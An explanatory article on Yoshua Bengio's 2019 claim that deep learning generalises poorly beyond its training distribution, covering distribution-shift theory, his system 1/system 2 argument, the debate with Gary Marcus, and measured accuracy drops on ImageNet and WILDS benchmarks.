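# Bengio's 2019 claim that deep learning generalises poorly beyond its training distribution, and the responses to it

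## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm sets the weights using a collection of examples, the training data. The network should then do well on cases that weren't among the examples, which researchers call generalisation. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had helped to found the field, argued that deep networks generalise well only to data like their training data, and that larger networks and datasets might not be enough to change that. Judging this claim requires a precise definition of "like the training data", which nobody quite has for the largest modern models.

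### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a hospital wants to train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It gathers old scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis. The scan is the input, x, and the diagnosis is the label, y. For each scan, the network outputs a probability of pneumonia, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the diagnosis. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. It goes through the whole collection many times to minimise the average loss over all the training examples. Theorists call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

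A network can reach a low training loss by memorising the scans it is trained on, so engineers hold some scans back. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual split: engineers use a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to check progress during training, and a test set only after training ends. If they keep reusing the same test set, information from it influences their design choices and the reported scores become unrealistic.

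A probability distribution gives every possible pair of scan and diagnosis a probability of turning up. This hospital's distribution, P, depends on who lives nearby, whom the doctors send for an X-ray, which machine takes the picture and how the radiologists record their findings. The i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") is that training and test examples are all independent draws from this one P. If it holds, the average loss on the test set is a fair estimate of the network's expected error,

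R(f, P) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f is the trained network and E stands for the average over everything P could produce, weighted by probability. More test scans make the estimate tighter. They don't make it an estimate of anything else. Shuffling one hospital's scans into two piles gives both piles the same machine, the same patients and the same habits, so a network that relies on some local quirk will do just as well on the test pile.

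In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network could do worse on chest X-rays from a hospital system it wasn't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, and a separate network could identify the hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.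 So a good part of the 0.931 probably came from recognising the hospital. However, networks trained at a single site did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from their own site, though the Indiana estimates are rough because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia.

### Why a low error under P guarantees nothing under Q

Call the new hospital's distribution Q. What matters there is R(f, Q), the same average taken over Q's pairs, and Q appears nowhere in R(f, P). Some further assumption has to link the two. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for yes-or-no classifiers that

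error under Q ≤ error under P + d(P, Q) + labelling difference.

d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two hospitals' input distributions assign to any one event, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The labelling difference measures how much the correct answers for the same input differ between the hospitals. Training lowers the error under P but does not change the other terms. Since no error rate exceeds 1, a d above 1 is enough to make the bound useless.

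A classifier can fail completely on a new distribution even when the new inputs are close to the training inputs and the labelling rule is consistent. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an artificial example. Its points are evenly spaced along a line. The training distribution uses every odd-numbered point, all with the correct label 0, and the new distribution uses every even-numbered point, all with the correct label 1. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no mistakes on the training distribution but gets every point in the new one wrong. The two sets of points can be as close together as you like, and no point has two correct labels.

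A more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, underlies this. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a version by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and you learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. One that gives 9 is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The observations can't favour 0 over 9, so preferring 0 requires an inductive bias, an assumption built into the learner that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

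The world isn't a random pick from 288 quintillion functions, so it's fair to make a mild assumption about it, such as smoothness. That assumption helps near the data but not far from it, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show with the sine wave in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Between −π and π, a certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine. Both curves are smooth, but they diverge widely beyond π. If the measurements are slightly noisy, no test confined to the original range can reliably identify which curve produced the data. Aguilar and colleagues then trained two identical networks on the sine in that range, giving one the plain number x and the other sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within the range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 156%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The second network had more or less been given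 the answer, so this method doesn't solve problems where the answer is unknown. But the result shows that two models with the same test score can have errors that differ by a factor of about 500 outside the range of the test.

### How one hospital can differ from another

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it meets in use. Most shifts are less hostile than the examples above, because something stays fixed. The usual way to classify them splits the joint probability of scan and diagnosis in one of two ways:

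P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the scan and P(x | y) the probability of a scan given the diagnosis.

If the new hospital has older patients, it will produce different scans, but a given scan may still mean the same thing. This is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. A common correction weights each training scan by Q(x)/P(x), so that scans typical of the new hospital count for more.

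In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't, as when a disease becomes more or less common while its appearance stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it at every hospital. About 82% of the flagged patients would have pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate of the disease, but only about 8% would at Indiana's. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) calls for recalibrating a model when it moves to a site with a different prevalence, and warns that accuracy scores also change with prevalence. A program that always answered "healthy" would be right 65.8% of the time at Mount Sinai and 99% of the time in Indiana.

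Concept shift is a change in the relation between scan and diagnosis. For example, the new hospital might record pneumonia only after a laboratory test, while the old one accepted a radiologist's reading. The same scan could then have a different correct label, and no amount of data from the old hospital would reveal the change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case, in which the inputs are identical but every probability flips from p to 1 − p, so the two tasks directly conflict.

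Real changes don't always fit one category. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists a new scanner as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify it separately, which seems safer. They add a third variable, the patient's actual anatomy, and treat the scan as an imperfect measurement of it, which a new scanner alters. If the new scanner shows healthy tissue in the shade of grey that the old one used for fluid, the same image means something different, and this changes P(y | x), which covariate shift assumes stays the same.

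The fourth case is new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the training scans include many patients with pneumonia and many with pacemakers, but never a patient with both. Each part is familiar, but the combination had zero probability under the training distribution. Researchers call success on such combinations systematic generalisation. Bengio (2019), in *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning*, gives the example of people combining known words in unlikely new ways. Formally, this is just another change in P(x), but reweighting can't correct for it because there are no training examples of the combination to weight. To handle the combination, the network has to have learned the parts separately.

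### Rain, umbrellas and mechanisms

Causal models offer a different account of what stays fixed. A structural causal model is a graph of causes and effects with one rule for how each variable arises from its direct causes. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain and umbrellas. The graph has one arrow, from rain to open umbrellas. One rule gives the chance of rain, and another gives the chance that people open their umbrellas when it rains and when it doesn't. Each rule is a mechanism and can change while the others stay the same.

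An intervention is a change imposed from outside the system on a variable or a mechanism. If a town's climate becomes wetter, more umbrellas will be open, but the rule connecting them to rain stays the same. An order for everyone to open an umbrella overrides that rule without bringing any rain. Because open umbrellas are normally good evidence of rain, a purely statistical learner can wrongly infer rain when people are only following the order. A model that starts with the probability of rain and then predicts umbrellas from rain fits data from a single distribution just as well as one that starts with umbrellas and predicts rain from them, and the difference between the two generally shows only when something changes.

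Pneumonia causes the shadows on a hospital scan, so a winter epidemic produces label shift, in which the disease becomes more common but its appearance on the scan stays the same. Castro and colleagues point out that causation can also run from image to label, as when a radiologist traces the outline of a tumour on a scan.

If shifts in the world usually change only one or two mechanisms at a time, then Q is no longer arbitrary, and a learner that knew the mechanisms could keep most of what it had learned. This assumption may fail. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on older patients with a high-resolution research scanner and then used on a different population with ordinary clinical machines, so that several things change at once.

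### Learning to learn

Meta-learning means training across many tasks so that the learner becomes better at learning a new one. For example, each task might be one hospital's scans. An inner loop starts the network from some initial weights and trains it in the ordinary way on a few dozen scans from one hospital. An outer loop measures how well the trained network does on further scans from the same hospital, adds up the results over all the hospitals, and changes the initial weights so that the networks trained in the next round will do better. The outer loop can also tune other things, such as the learning rule or part of the network that all tasks share.

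A network that works at a new hospital straight away has generalised out of distribution, which Bengio calls zero-shot generalisation. If it first needs fifty of the new hospital's scans, it has adapted quickly, which is useful but easier. Bengio calls this k-shot generalisation, where k is the number of new examples.

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to meta-learning. Ebtekar and colleagues repeat the counting argument with each whole task as a single data point, and show that the tasks already seen give no reason to expect one possible next task over another. Training on forty hospitals helps with the forty-first only if the forty-first resembles them in some way the learner is already disposed to pick up.

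### When the training data is much of the internet

All of this assumes that someone can specify P, which is roughly feasible for a hospital's X-rays but not for a large language model. Developers often don't disclose the training data, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that a single P would be too coarse even if they did. These models train in stages, first on a large body of text, then on instructions with good responses, then on human preferences, and each stage has its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format can be ordinary in the first stage's distribution but fall outside the second's. A model that fails on such a request may have the knowledge it needs and still not follow the instruction.

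The absence of a test question from the training data is weak evidence that answering it requires generalising beyond that data, because almost any long sentence is new word for word, and removing exact copies leaves many reworded ones behind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for items with the same content as a test question in different words, such that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. The best standard filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Further training on reworded items from a set of reasoning puzzles, at about the rate at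 which such duplicates occur naturally, raised accuracy on *other* puzzles from the set by 10 to 11 percentage points. This generalisation was narrow, since in their wider experiments the gains mostly did not extend to related tests.

The same difficulty arises with whole styles of image. Researchers used to train networks on photographs and test them on sketches and paintings, which were unfamiliar to the networks. CLIP, a later model that learns from captioned images off the web, did remarkably well on sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in a web collection of about 200 million images of the kind used to train CLIP. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of the apparent improvement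 in generalisation had therefore come from training on the same styles of image that were used in the test.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a broad mixture of training data makes many targets "less exotic", which may be good news for someone who only wants a working model. It also notes that the target changes, because a model's answers influence how users prompt it and automated graders shape the data for the next round of training. For someone testing Bengio's claim, though, a high score from a web-trained model could mean either that the model went beyond its training distribution or that the distribution already covered the test. The cleanest way to separate these explanations is to train a model from scratch on data the experimenters control, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, but such models are usually much smaller than the ones people use.

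## What Bengio claimed in 2019, and his argument for it

Bengio made this claim several times in 2019, first in a research paper and then in a series of talks. His wording varied, and he phrased one important part as a question.

### A year of statements

The January paper that introduced the rain and umbrellas example begins with a mild version of the claim, that current methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution". Bengio and colleagues gave no measurement with it. They meant related distributions, in which familiar concepts appear in circumstances that someone's actions have changed. They granted that no learner can transfer its knowledge to an unrelated distribution without assuming something. Their experiments used artificial data, and they wrote that the approach needed much more work.

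Synced's *Bengio and Marcus at World AI Summit in Montréal* (2019) reports that in April Bengio told an audience from industry and academia that models "cheat" by relying on superficial statistical regularities, and so remain vulnerable to out-of-distribution examples. He added that people generalise better than other animals because they have a more accurate internal model of cause and effect.

In two lectures in autumn 2019, Bengio showed nearly the same slide about what machine learning lacked. In *Deep Learning for AI*, given in Heidelberg on 23 September, Bengio (2019) listed three gaps: learning theory dealt only with generalisation within one distribution, models did poorly on modified distributions or needed many examples to adapt, and models were bad at reusing knowledge. Speaking remotely to Peking University on 8 October, he added to the last point that people are good at systematic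 generalisation.

Bengio made the claim most fully in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), his keynote on 11 December in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Twelve days later he debated Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning.

These statements contain five claims, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the next:

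1. Learning theory covers only generalisation within a single distribution.
2. Systems in use lose accuracy when conditions change.
3. Larger datasets, models and computers may not be enough to fix this.
4. People cope with change through slow, deliberate thought that recombines what they know.
5. Networks could gain the same ability by learning from changes in distribution, if they had a suitable structure.

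### What deep learning lacked

The claim about learning theory is more fairly read as saying that theory gave no useful guarantee for the changes in distribution that systems meet in practice. Taken literally, it is false, because Ben-David and colleagues had published their bound on the error under a second distribution ten years earlier, though that bound is useless when the two distributions are far apart. A theorem that put a tight limit on the error under realistic assumptions about how the world changes would refute the fairer reading. Bengio evidently thought nobody had such a theorem by 2021. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, quote him telling a conference that year that "we need a new learning theory" for out-of-distribution generalisation.

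In an October interview excerpted in Slashdot's *An AI Pioneer Wants His Algorithms To Understand the 'Why'* (2019), Bengio said that current approaches assume a system will meet the same kind of data it trained on, and that in real life this is often not the case. That may well be true, but whether systems lose accuracy as a result, and how much, has to be measured. The pneumonia networks gave mixed results, as the one trained on data from two hospital systems did worse in Indiana and the single-site ones did not. A fair test would also have people try the same new cases, because if their scores fall just as far, the new cases may simply be harder.

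Bengio's wording covers a second kind of failure, in which a network needs too many examples to recover after a change. A network that did badly at a new hospital but recovered after five scans would be a poor example of the problem he described.

On an early slide of the keynote, Bengio asked, "Is it enough to just grow datasets, model sizes, computer speed?" Below the question he listed ways in which AI was still far from human level, including its need for many examples, its dependence on labels from people and its stupid errors. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), he told the audience that "some people" thought it might be enough to "just get a bigger brain". He clearly doubted it, since he went on to list what deep learning was missing, but none of his slides reports an experiment on scaling. The firmer statement that current systems have flaws "that will not be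 fixed by making them bigger" is the TechTalks writer's, not Bengio's.

Researchers could test Bengio's doubt about scale by enlarging a network while keeping its training data fixed, then checking whether its errors under changed conditions fall along with its errors under familiar ones. If the gap between the two stayed wide at every size, that would support Bengio. Results from enlarging the dataset are harder to interpret, because a larger dataset may simply include the test conditions, and the network could then succeed without getting better at handling unfamiliar ones. Even so, the answer to Bengio's question would arguably be yes, since he asked only whether growth is enough.

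### System 1 and system 2

Bengio took the terms "system 1" and "system 2" from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman had popularised them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In Bengio's version, system 1 is fast, intuitive, unconscious, habitual and non-linguistic, and it covers what deep learning could already do. System 2 is slow, logical, sequential, conscious, linguistic and algorithmic, and it includes planning and reasoning. Bengio assigned it to "future DL".

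Bengio's example, as TechTalks retold it, was driving. In a familiar neighbourhood you can steer by habit while holding a conversation. In an unfamiliar one you have to read the signs, check a map and think about where you're going. He argued that the second kind of driving generalises more powerfully because it uses system 2, which works with concepts that a person can recombine at will. He also gave the example of escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. Someone who has never seen or heard of this can still work it out from what they know about headrests and glass.

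In the October lecture, Bengio pointed out that deliberate thought also lets people mentally rehearse dangerous situations, far from anything they have experienced, without running the risk. But he thought this system 2 thinking was too slow for everyday use, and suggested that people turn its results into system 1 habits through practice.

This is a claim about human psychology, and Bengio supported it with examples rather than experiments on people. Researchers could test it by giving people a distracting second task in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. If people rely on deliberate thought to handle unfamiliar situations, the distraction should impair their performance much more there.

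Some human and animal abilities don't fit the claim well. TechTalks gives the example of putting on sunglasses, which greatly changes the input to the eyes. People adjust within moments, surely without reasoning about it. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked up the pattern of sequences such as "la ta ta" and recognised it in entirely different syllables. He also cites evidence that honeybees can extend what they know about the sun's path to lighting conditions they haven't met. So deliberate thought can't be the only way that animals generalise beyond their experience, though it may still be how people manage the hardest cases, such as the headrest.

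Kahneman was wary of how AI researchers used his terms. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) quote him saying at a conference that year that "System 1 certainly knows language", which contradicts the "non-linguistic" in Bengio's table. Hamilton and colleagues report that in December 2020 he said people may have adopted the two-systems idea more than they should have. This warning weakens Bengio's argument only slightly, because Bengio also described the systems on his slides as categories of task, and the difference between recognising a face and planning an unfamiliar route doesn't depend on the brain having two separate parts.

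### Why shuffling the data loses information

Bengio noted that when agents (people, animals or machines that act) do something, they change the distribution they face. Other agents' actions also change it, as do moves to new places, sensors or goals. An agent therefore can't rely on the i.i.d. assumption. Because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that learning requires some assumption, he proposed assuming instead that most changes come from an intervention on only a few causes or mechanisms. He reasoned that an action's direct effects are limited because it happens at one place and time.

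Bengio illustrated this in Heidelberg with the example of a person closing their eyes. Nearly everything they see changes, so a model of the pixels would have to revise almost all its predictions. A model of the objects in the room would need to change only one fact, that the eyes are now shut. A learner that represents the world in the right variables therefore has little to update after a change and should need few examples to do so.

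This suggested to Bengio that researchers were wasting useful information by shuffling data from many times and places before splitting it into training and test sets. Shuffling removes the record of which examples came from where. "We destroy important information about those changes in distribution," he said in the keynote, according to TechTalks.

In the pneumonia study, for example, signs that a scan came from Mount Sinai were good evidence of disease in the pooled data. If engineers keep the two hospitals' data separate, they can see that those signs don't help predict disease within either hospital, while shadows on the lungs do in both.

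Léon Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook, made this complaint before Bengio did. In May he argued that engineers should keep data from different times, places or experimental conditions in separate sets, according to MIT Technology Review's *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*. In October Bengio credited the line "Nature does not shuffle environments, we shouldn't" to Bottou.

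Bengio wanted to go further and make performance after a change in distribution part of the training objective. In meta-learning, the outer loop could select the internal organisation that best helped a network cope with the next change. The January paper used this idea to tell cause from effect, by measuring how quickly competing models adapt. Bengio also wanted networks built from modules that exchange only a little information, through a bottleneck that, like conscious attention, admits a few concepts at a time. He presented this as a research programme. He proposed in his keynote abstract that these ingredients "should facilitate" reusing knowledge in new combinations, and he labelled the central assumptions hypotheses.

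The fairest test would compare a network trained this way with an ordinary one given the same data and computing power, on kinds of change absent from that data. If the ordinary network performed as well, the additions would be unnecessary.

The assumption that changes are small is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues say changes are small when the learner represents its knowledge appropriately, so if a change looks large, a defender can always blame the representation. They admit that the underlying idea, that only a few real mechanisms have changed, is difficult to verify directly. This idea also seems to fit some changes, such as an agent closing a door, much better than others, such as moving a medical system to a new hospital.

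### The debate with Marcus

Bengio and Marcus debated on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio directed. The organiser's page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists Vincent Boucher as moderator. Marcus had repeatedly criticised deep learning on Twitter over the previous year. DeepLearning.AI's article *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes the conversation as "remarkably civil".

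Marcus agreed with Bengio that deep learning generalises poorly beyond its training distribution. In the paper he published two months later, he quoted Bengio's January sentence about methods that "seem weak" and called this problem a key weakness of the field. He was sympathetic to Bengio's proposals for finding causes and modular structure, but wrote, "I don't think they will suffice." He wanted hybrid systems that combine deep learning with explicit symbols and rules, a store of abstract knowledge, and internal models of the world that a program can reason over.

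His simplest argument uses binary numbers. A network is trained on four inputs, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with an identical output. People shown these examples quickly conclude that the output copies the input. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, learns the examples and also copies 1110 correctly. Given 1111, however, it typically outputs 1110. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the network has learned to put a 0 there whatever the input. Marcus had reported in 1998 that adding layers or units made no difference. A computer program avoids the problem by using a variable. The rule y = x works for every x, including values that nobody has tried.

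The example shows that this kind of network lacks a useful inductive bias, but not that the remedy must be symbolic. "Copy three digits and write a zero" fits all four training examples as well as "copy everything" does. A network that applied the same weights to each digit would have learned to copy from the first three, and would then copy the fourth as well, without any explicit variable. But someone would have to know in advance that all the digits should be treated the same way, and build the network accordingly. This supports a good part of Marcus's case that some operations have to work independently of experience.

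Marcus also used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example. When the prompt said that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, the model gave the number remaining as seventeen. Marcus thought that larger datasets and design refinements would help somewhat, but that the field needed a more fundamental rethink. One model's arithmetic is weak evidence for such a rethink, because a larger model might get the sum right.

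Bengio rejected a return to symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. In Heidelberg he argued that people can't put much of their common sense into words, so they can't write it down for a machine. He added that classical systems learned little, handled uncertainty badly and didn't connect their symbols to perception. In the keynote he also said that a reasoner has to search among a huge number of possible next steps, and he wanted a trained system 1 to suggest the promising ones.

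He also wanted to keep distributed representations, in which a network stores each concept as a list of numbers so that similar concepts have similar lists. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain the advantage using the days of the week. If the lists for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly the same, most of what the network learns about one applies automatically to the other. If each day were only a symbol, someone would have to write a rule saying that the two are similar.

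Bengio had made a broader argument in 2018, telling the writer Martin Ford that "your brain is all neural networks" (quoted in TechTalks). This supports the view that some network can reason, but it doesn't show that the usual training methods will find one. It also leaves open whether the brain uses its neurons to handle symbols. Marcus explicitly allowed for artificial networks that would handle symbols in this way.

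The two positions were therefore closer than the word "debate" suggests. Bengio wanted networks to manipulate variables and instances and to break knowledge into exchangeable pieces, as symbolic programs do. He planned to do this with attention, a mechanism that selects which pieces of information a network uses. If each piece carried a name along with its value, the network could keep track of where the value came from, much as a program does. Marcus recognised this as a standard technique of symbol manipulation and took it as a sign that the dispute was easing. *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (Smith, 2020) reported common ground on hybrid systems and differences over terminology and history. Yet according to TechTalks, less than two weeks before the debate Bengio had corrected an audience member at his keynote who called his approach a hybrid.

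Both sides could claim the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which explores a tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to judge the positions. Marcus counts it as a hybrid, and notes that the networks play less well without the search. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton suggest it as a model of how fast system 1 networks might guide system 2 planning. Labels aside, experiments could address the remaining question of whether a network can learn to handle variables reliably from data or programmers have to build that ability in.

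### The 2021 Turing lecture

Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning. Their joint lecture appeared in July 2021 under the same title as Bengio's Heidelberg talk. They agreed that scaling often improves performance dramatically, and noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced noticeably better text than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. But they turned the earlier question about scale into an assertion, writing that current deep learning had fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone".

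They named three weaknesses of deep learning. First, networks needed far more labelled examples or trials than people do. Second, they were less robust than people to changes in distribution, which people could adapt to from very few examples. Third, they did best at perception and other system 1 tasks, while work on tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". Because of reliance on the i.i.d. assumption, they wrote, the performance of the best AI systems "tends to take a hit" between the lab and the field, but they gave no figures for the drop.

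The lecture also describes human abilities more exactly than the 2019 talks did. It says that people can understand combinations of concepts that were extremely unlikely in their experience, as when they imagine driving a vehicle on the moon, but only if the combination follows patterns of grammar and meaning they already know. Human generalisation therefore has limits too, so a fair comparison shouldn't expect a network to cope with arbitrary novelty.

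Bengio, LeCun and Hinton were less certain about the remedies. They left open how to design networks that adapt quickly by reusing what they know, and how to train networks to capture the causal structure of the world. They cited the transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-3, and a modular network that Bengio had helped to develop as initial steps towards fast reuse. A very large transformer that generalised well to new conditions would therefore count against Bengio's doubts about scale but fit his view that a network needs the right structure.

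## How much accuracy is lost when conditions change

By the time of the Turing lecture, other researchers had measured how much accuracy AI systems lose when conditions change, mostly in image recognition. The losses vary a great deal with the kind of change, and some changes cause almost none. Networks' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, and by about 23 points on data from a new hospital.

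### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, dominated vision research in the 2010s. Its standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, such as payphones and rocking chairs. By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning networks against the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

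Recht and colleagues collected candidate images from about the same years as ImageNet's on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet. They showed paid workers grids of 48 candidates for a class and asked them to pick the ones that belonged. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it was its "selection frequency". The team then chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies roughly matched those of the original test images.

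Every network tested was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy, because with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. Overuse of the old test set doesn't explain it either. If years of tuning had fitted networks to the old images, the newest networks should have shown the smallest gains on new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The remaining explanation is an unintended difference between the distributions of the old and new images.

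A very slight difference in how test images are chosen is enough to change accuracy. Besides their matched set, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original test, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often. The labels were correct in all three sets. The 11.8-point drop therefore partly reflects how workers' clicks were used to select images, and a different reasonable choice would have made it much smaller.

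A drop like this supports Bengio's claim only if people's accuracy doesn't fall too. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in average human accuracy between the old images and the new, even though they used the images that networks found hardest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites later work which found that people also do about equally well on the two ImageNet tests. Nobody can say exactly what makes the new images harder for networks but not for people, which limits what we can learn from them about the ability networks lack.

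In other cases the cause is easier to identify, as when a network relies on the background of an image. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, which might classify any animal on green grass as a cow. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that simple classifiers relied on such cues even in tasks so easy that they should not have needed them. The researchers traced this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a misleading correlation creates in the training data.

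### Hospitals, cameras and wheat fields

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets for testing systems on changes they meet in actual use. One dataset contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. A standard network classified 93.2% of new patches correctly when they came from the hospitals it had trained on, and 70.3% when they came from another hospital.

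Another dataset contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, which take a picture when an animal passes. The network has to identify which of 182 species each picture shows. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, an angle and a typical light. Koh and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, which scores each species on missed animals and false alarms, then gives all species equal weight. The score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras the network hadn't trained on.

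Here are the results for six of the ten, all from ordinary training by ERM:

| Task | What is new in the test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumour in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming species in wildlife photos | Cameras | 47.0 (macro F1) | 31.0 (macro F1) |
| Finding heads of wheat in field photos | Countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
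| Spotting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing method and class names in code | Code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Pictures from a new place may be harder to interpret. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, and crowded heads are difficult to tell apart whatever the network trained on. To account for this in the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second network on data that included the test conditions, then compared the two networks on the same kind of test data. The gaps in those rows come from what was missing in training, not from harder pictures. The tissue figures lack this control and varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital.

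A more serious limitation is that Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy fell. They also describe real changes that caused no appreciable drop, including new locations for object recognition in self-driving cars and new users for sentiment analysis of Yelp reviews. WILDS is good evidence that large losses occur in realistic settings, but it doesn't show how common they are. Bengio's claim needs evidence of both because he stated it for deep learning in general.

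On the WILDS benchmark, three algorithms designed to handle distribution shift mostly did no better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported a similar result.

### Accuracy on the line

The old and new ImageNet scores had a curious regularity. If you plot each network as a point, with its accuracy on the old test along the bottom and its accuracy on the new test up the side, the points fall almost exactly on a line. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted

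new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern on other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. They found it on satellite images, wildlife camera photos and several variants of CIFAR-10. On most of these, ordinary accuracy accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy under shift, once they had stretched both axes near 0% and 100%. The fit was looser for the wildlife photos. On CIFAR-10 and one of its re-collected test sets, they varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the share of the training images used, from 1% to 80%. These changes altered the models' accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. Older methods that aren't neural networks, such as nearest neighbours, also lay on it.

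This comes close to testing Bengio's doubt about scale, which requires enlarging the network while keeping the same kind of training data. Errors fell under both familiar and changed conditions, but how far the gap closed depended on the dataset. From AlexNet to the best network of 2018, accuracy on the old ImageNet test rose by 26 points, while the gap in accuracy between the old and new tests shrank only from 12.5 points to 10.7. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 11 points for an early deep network and 2.9 for the best later one.

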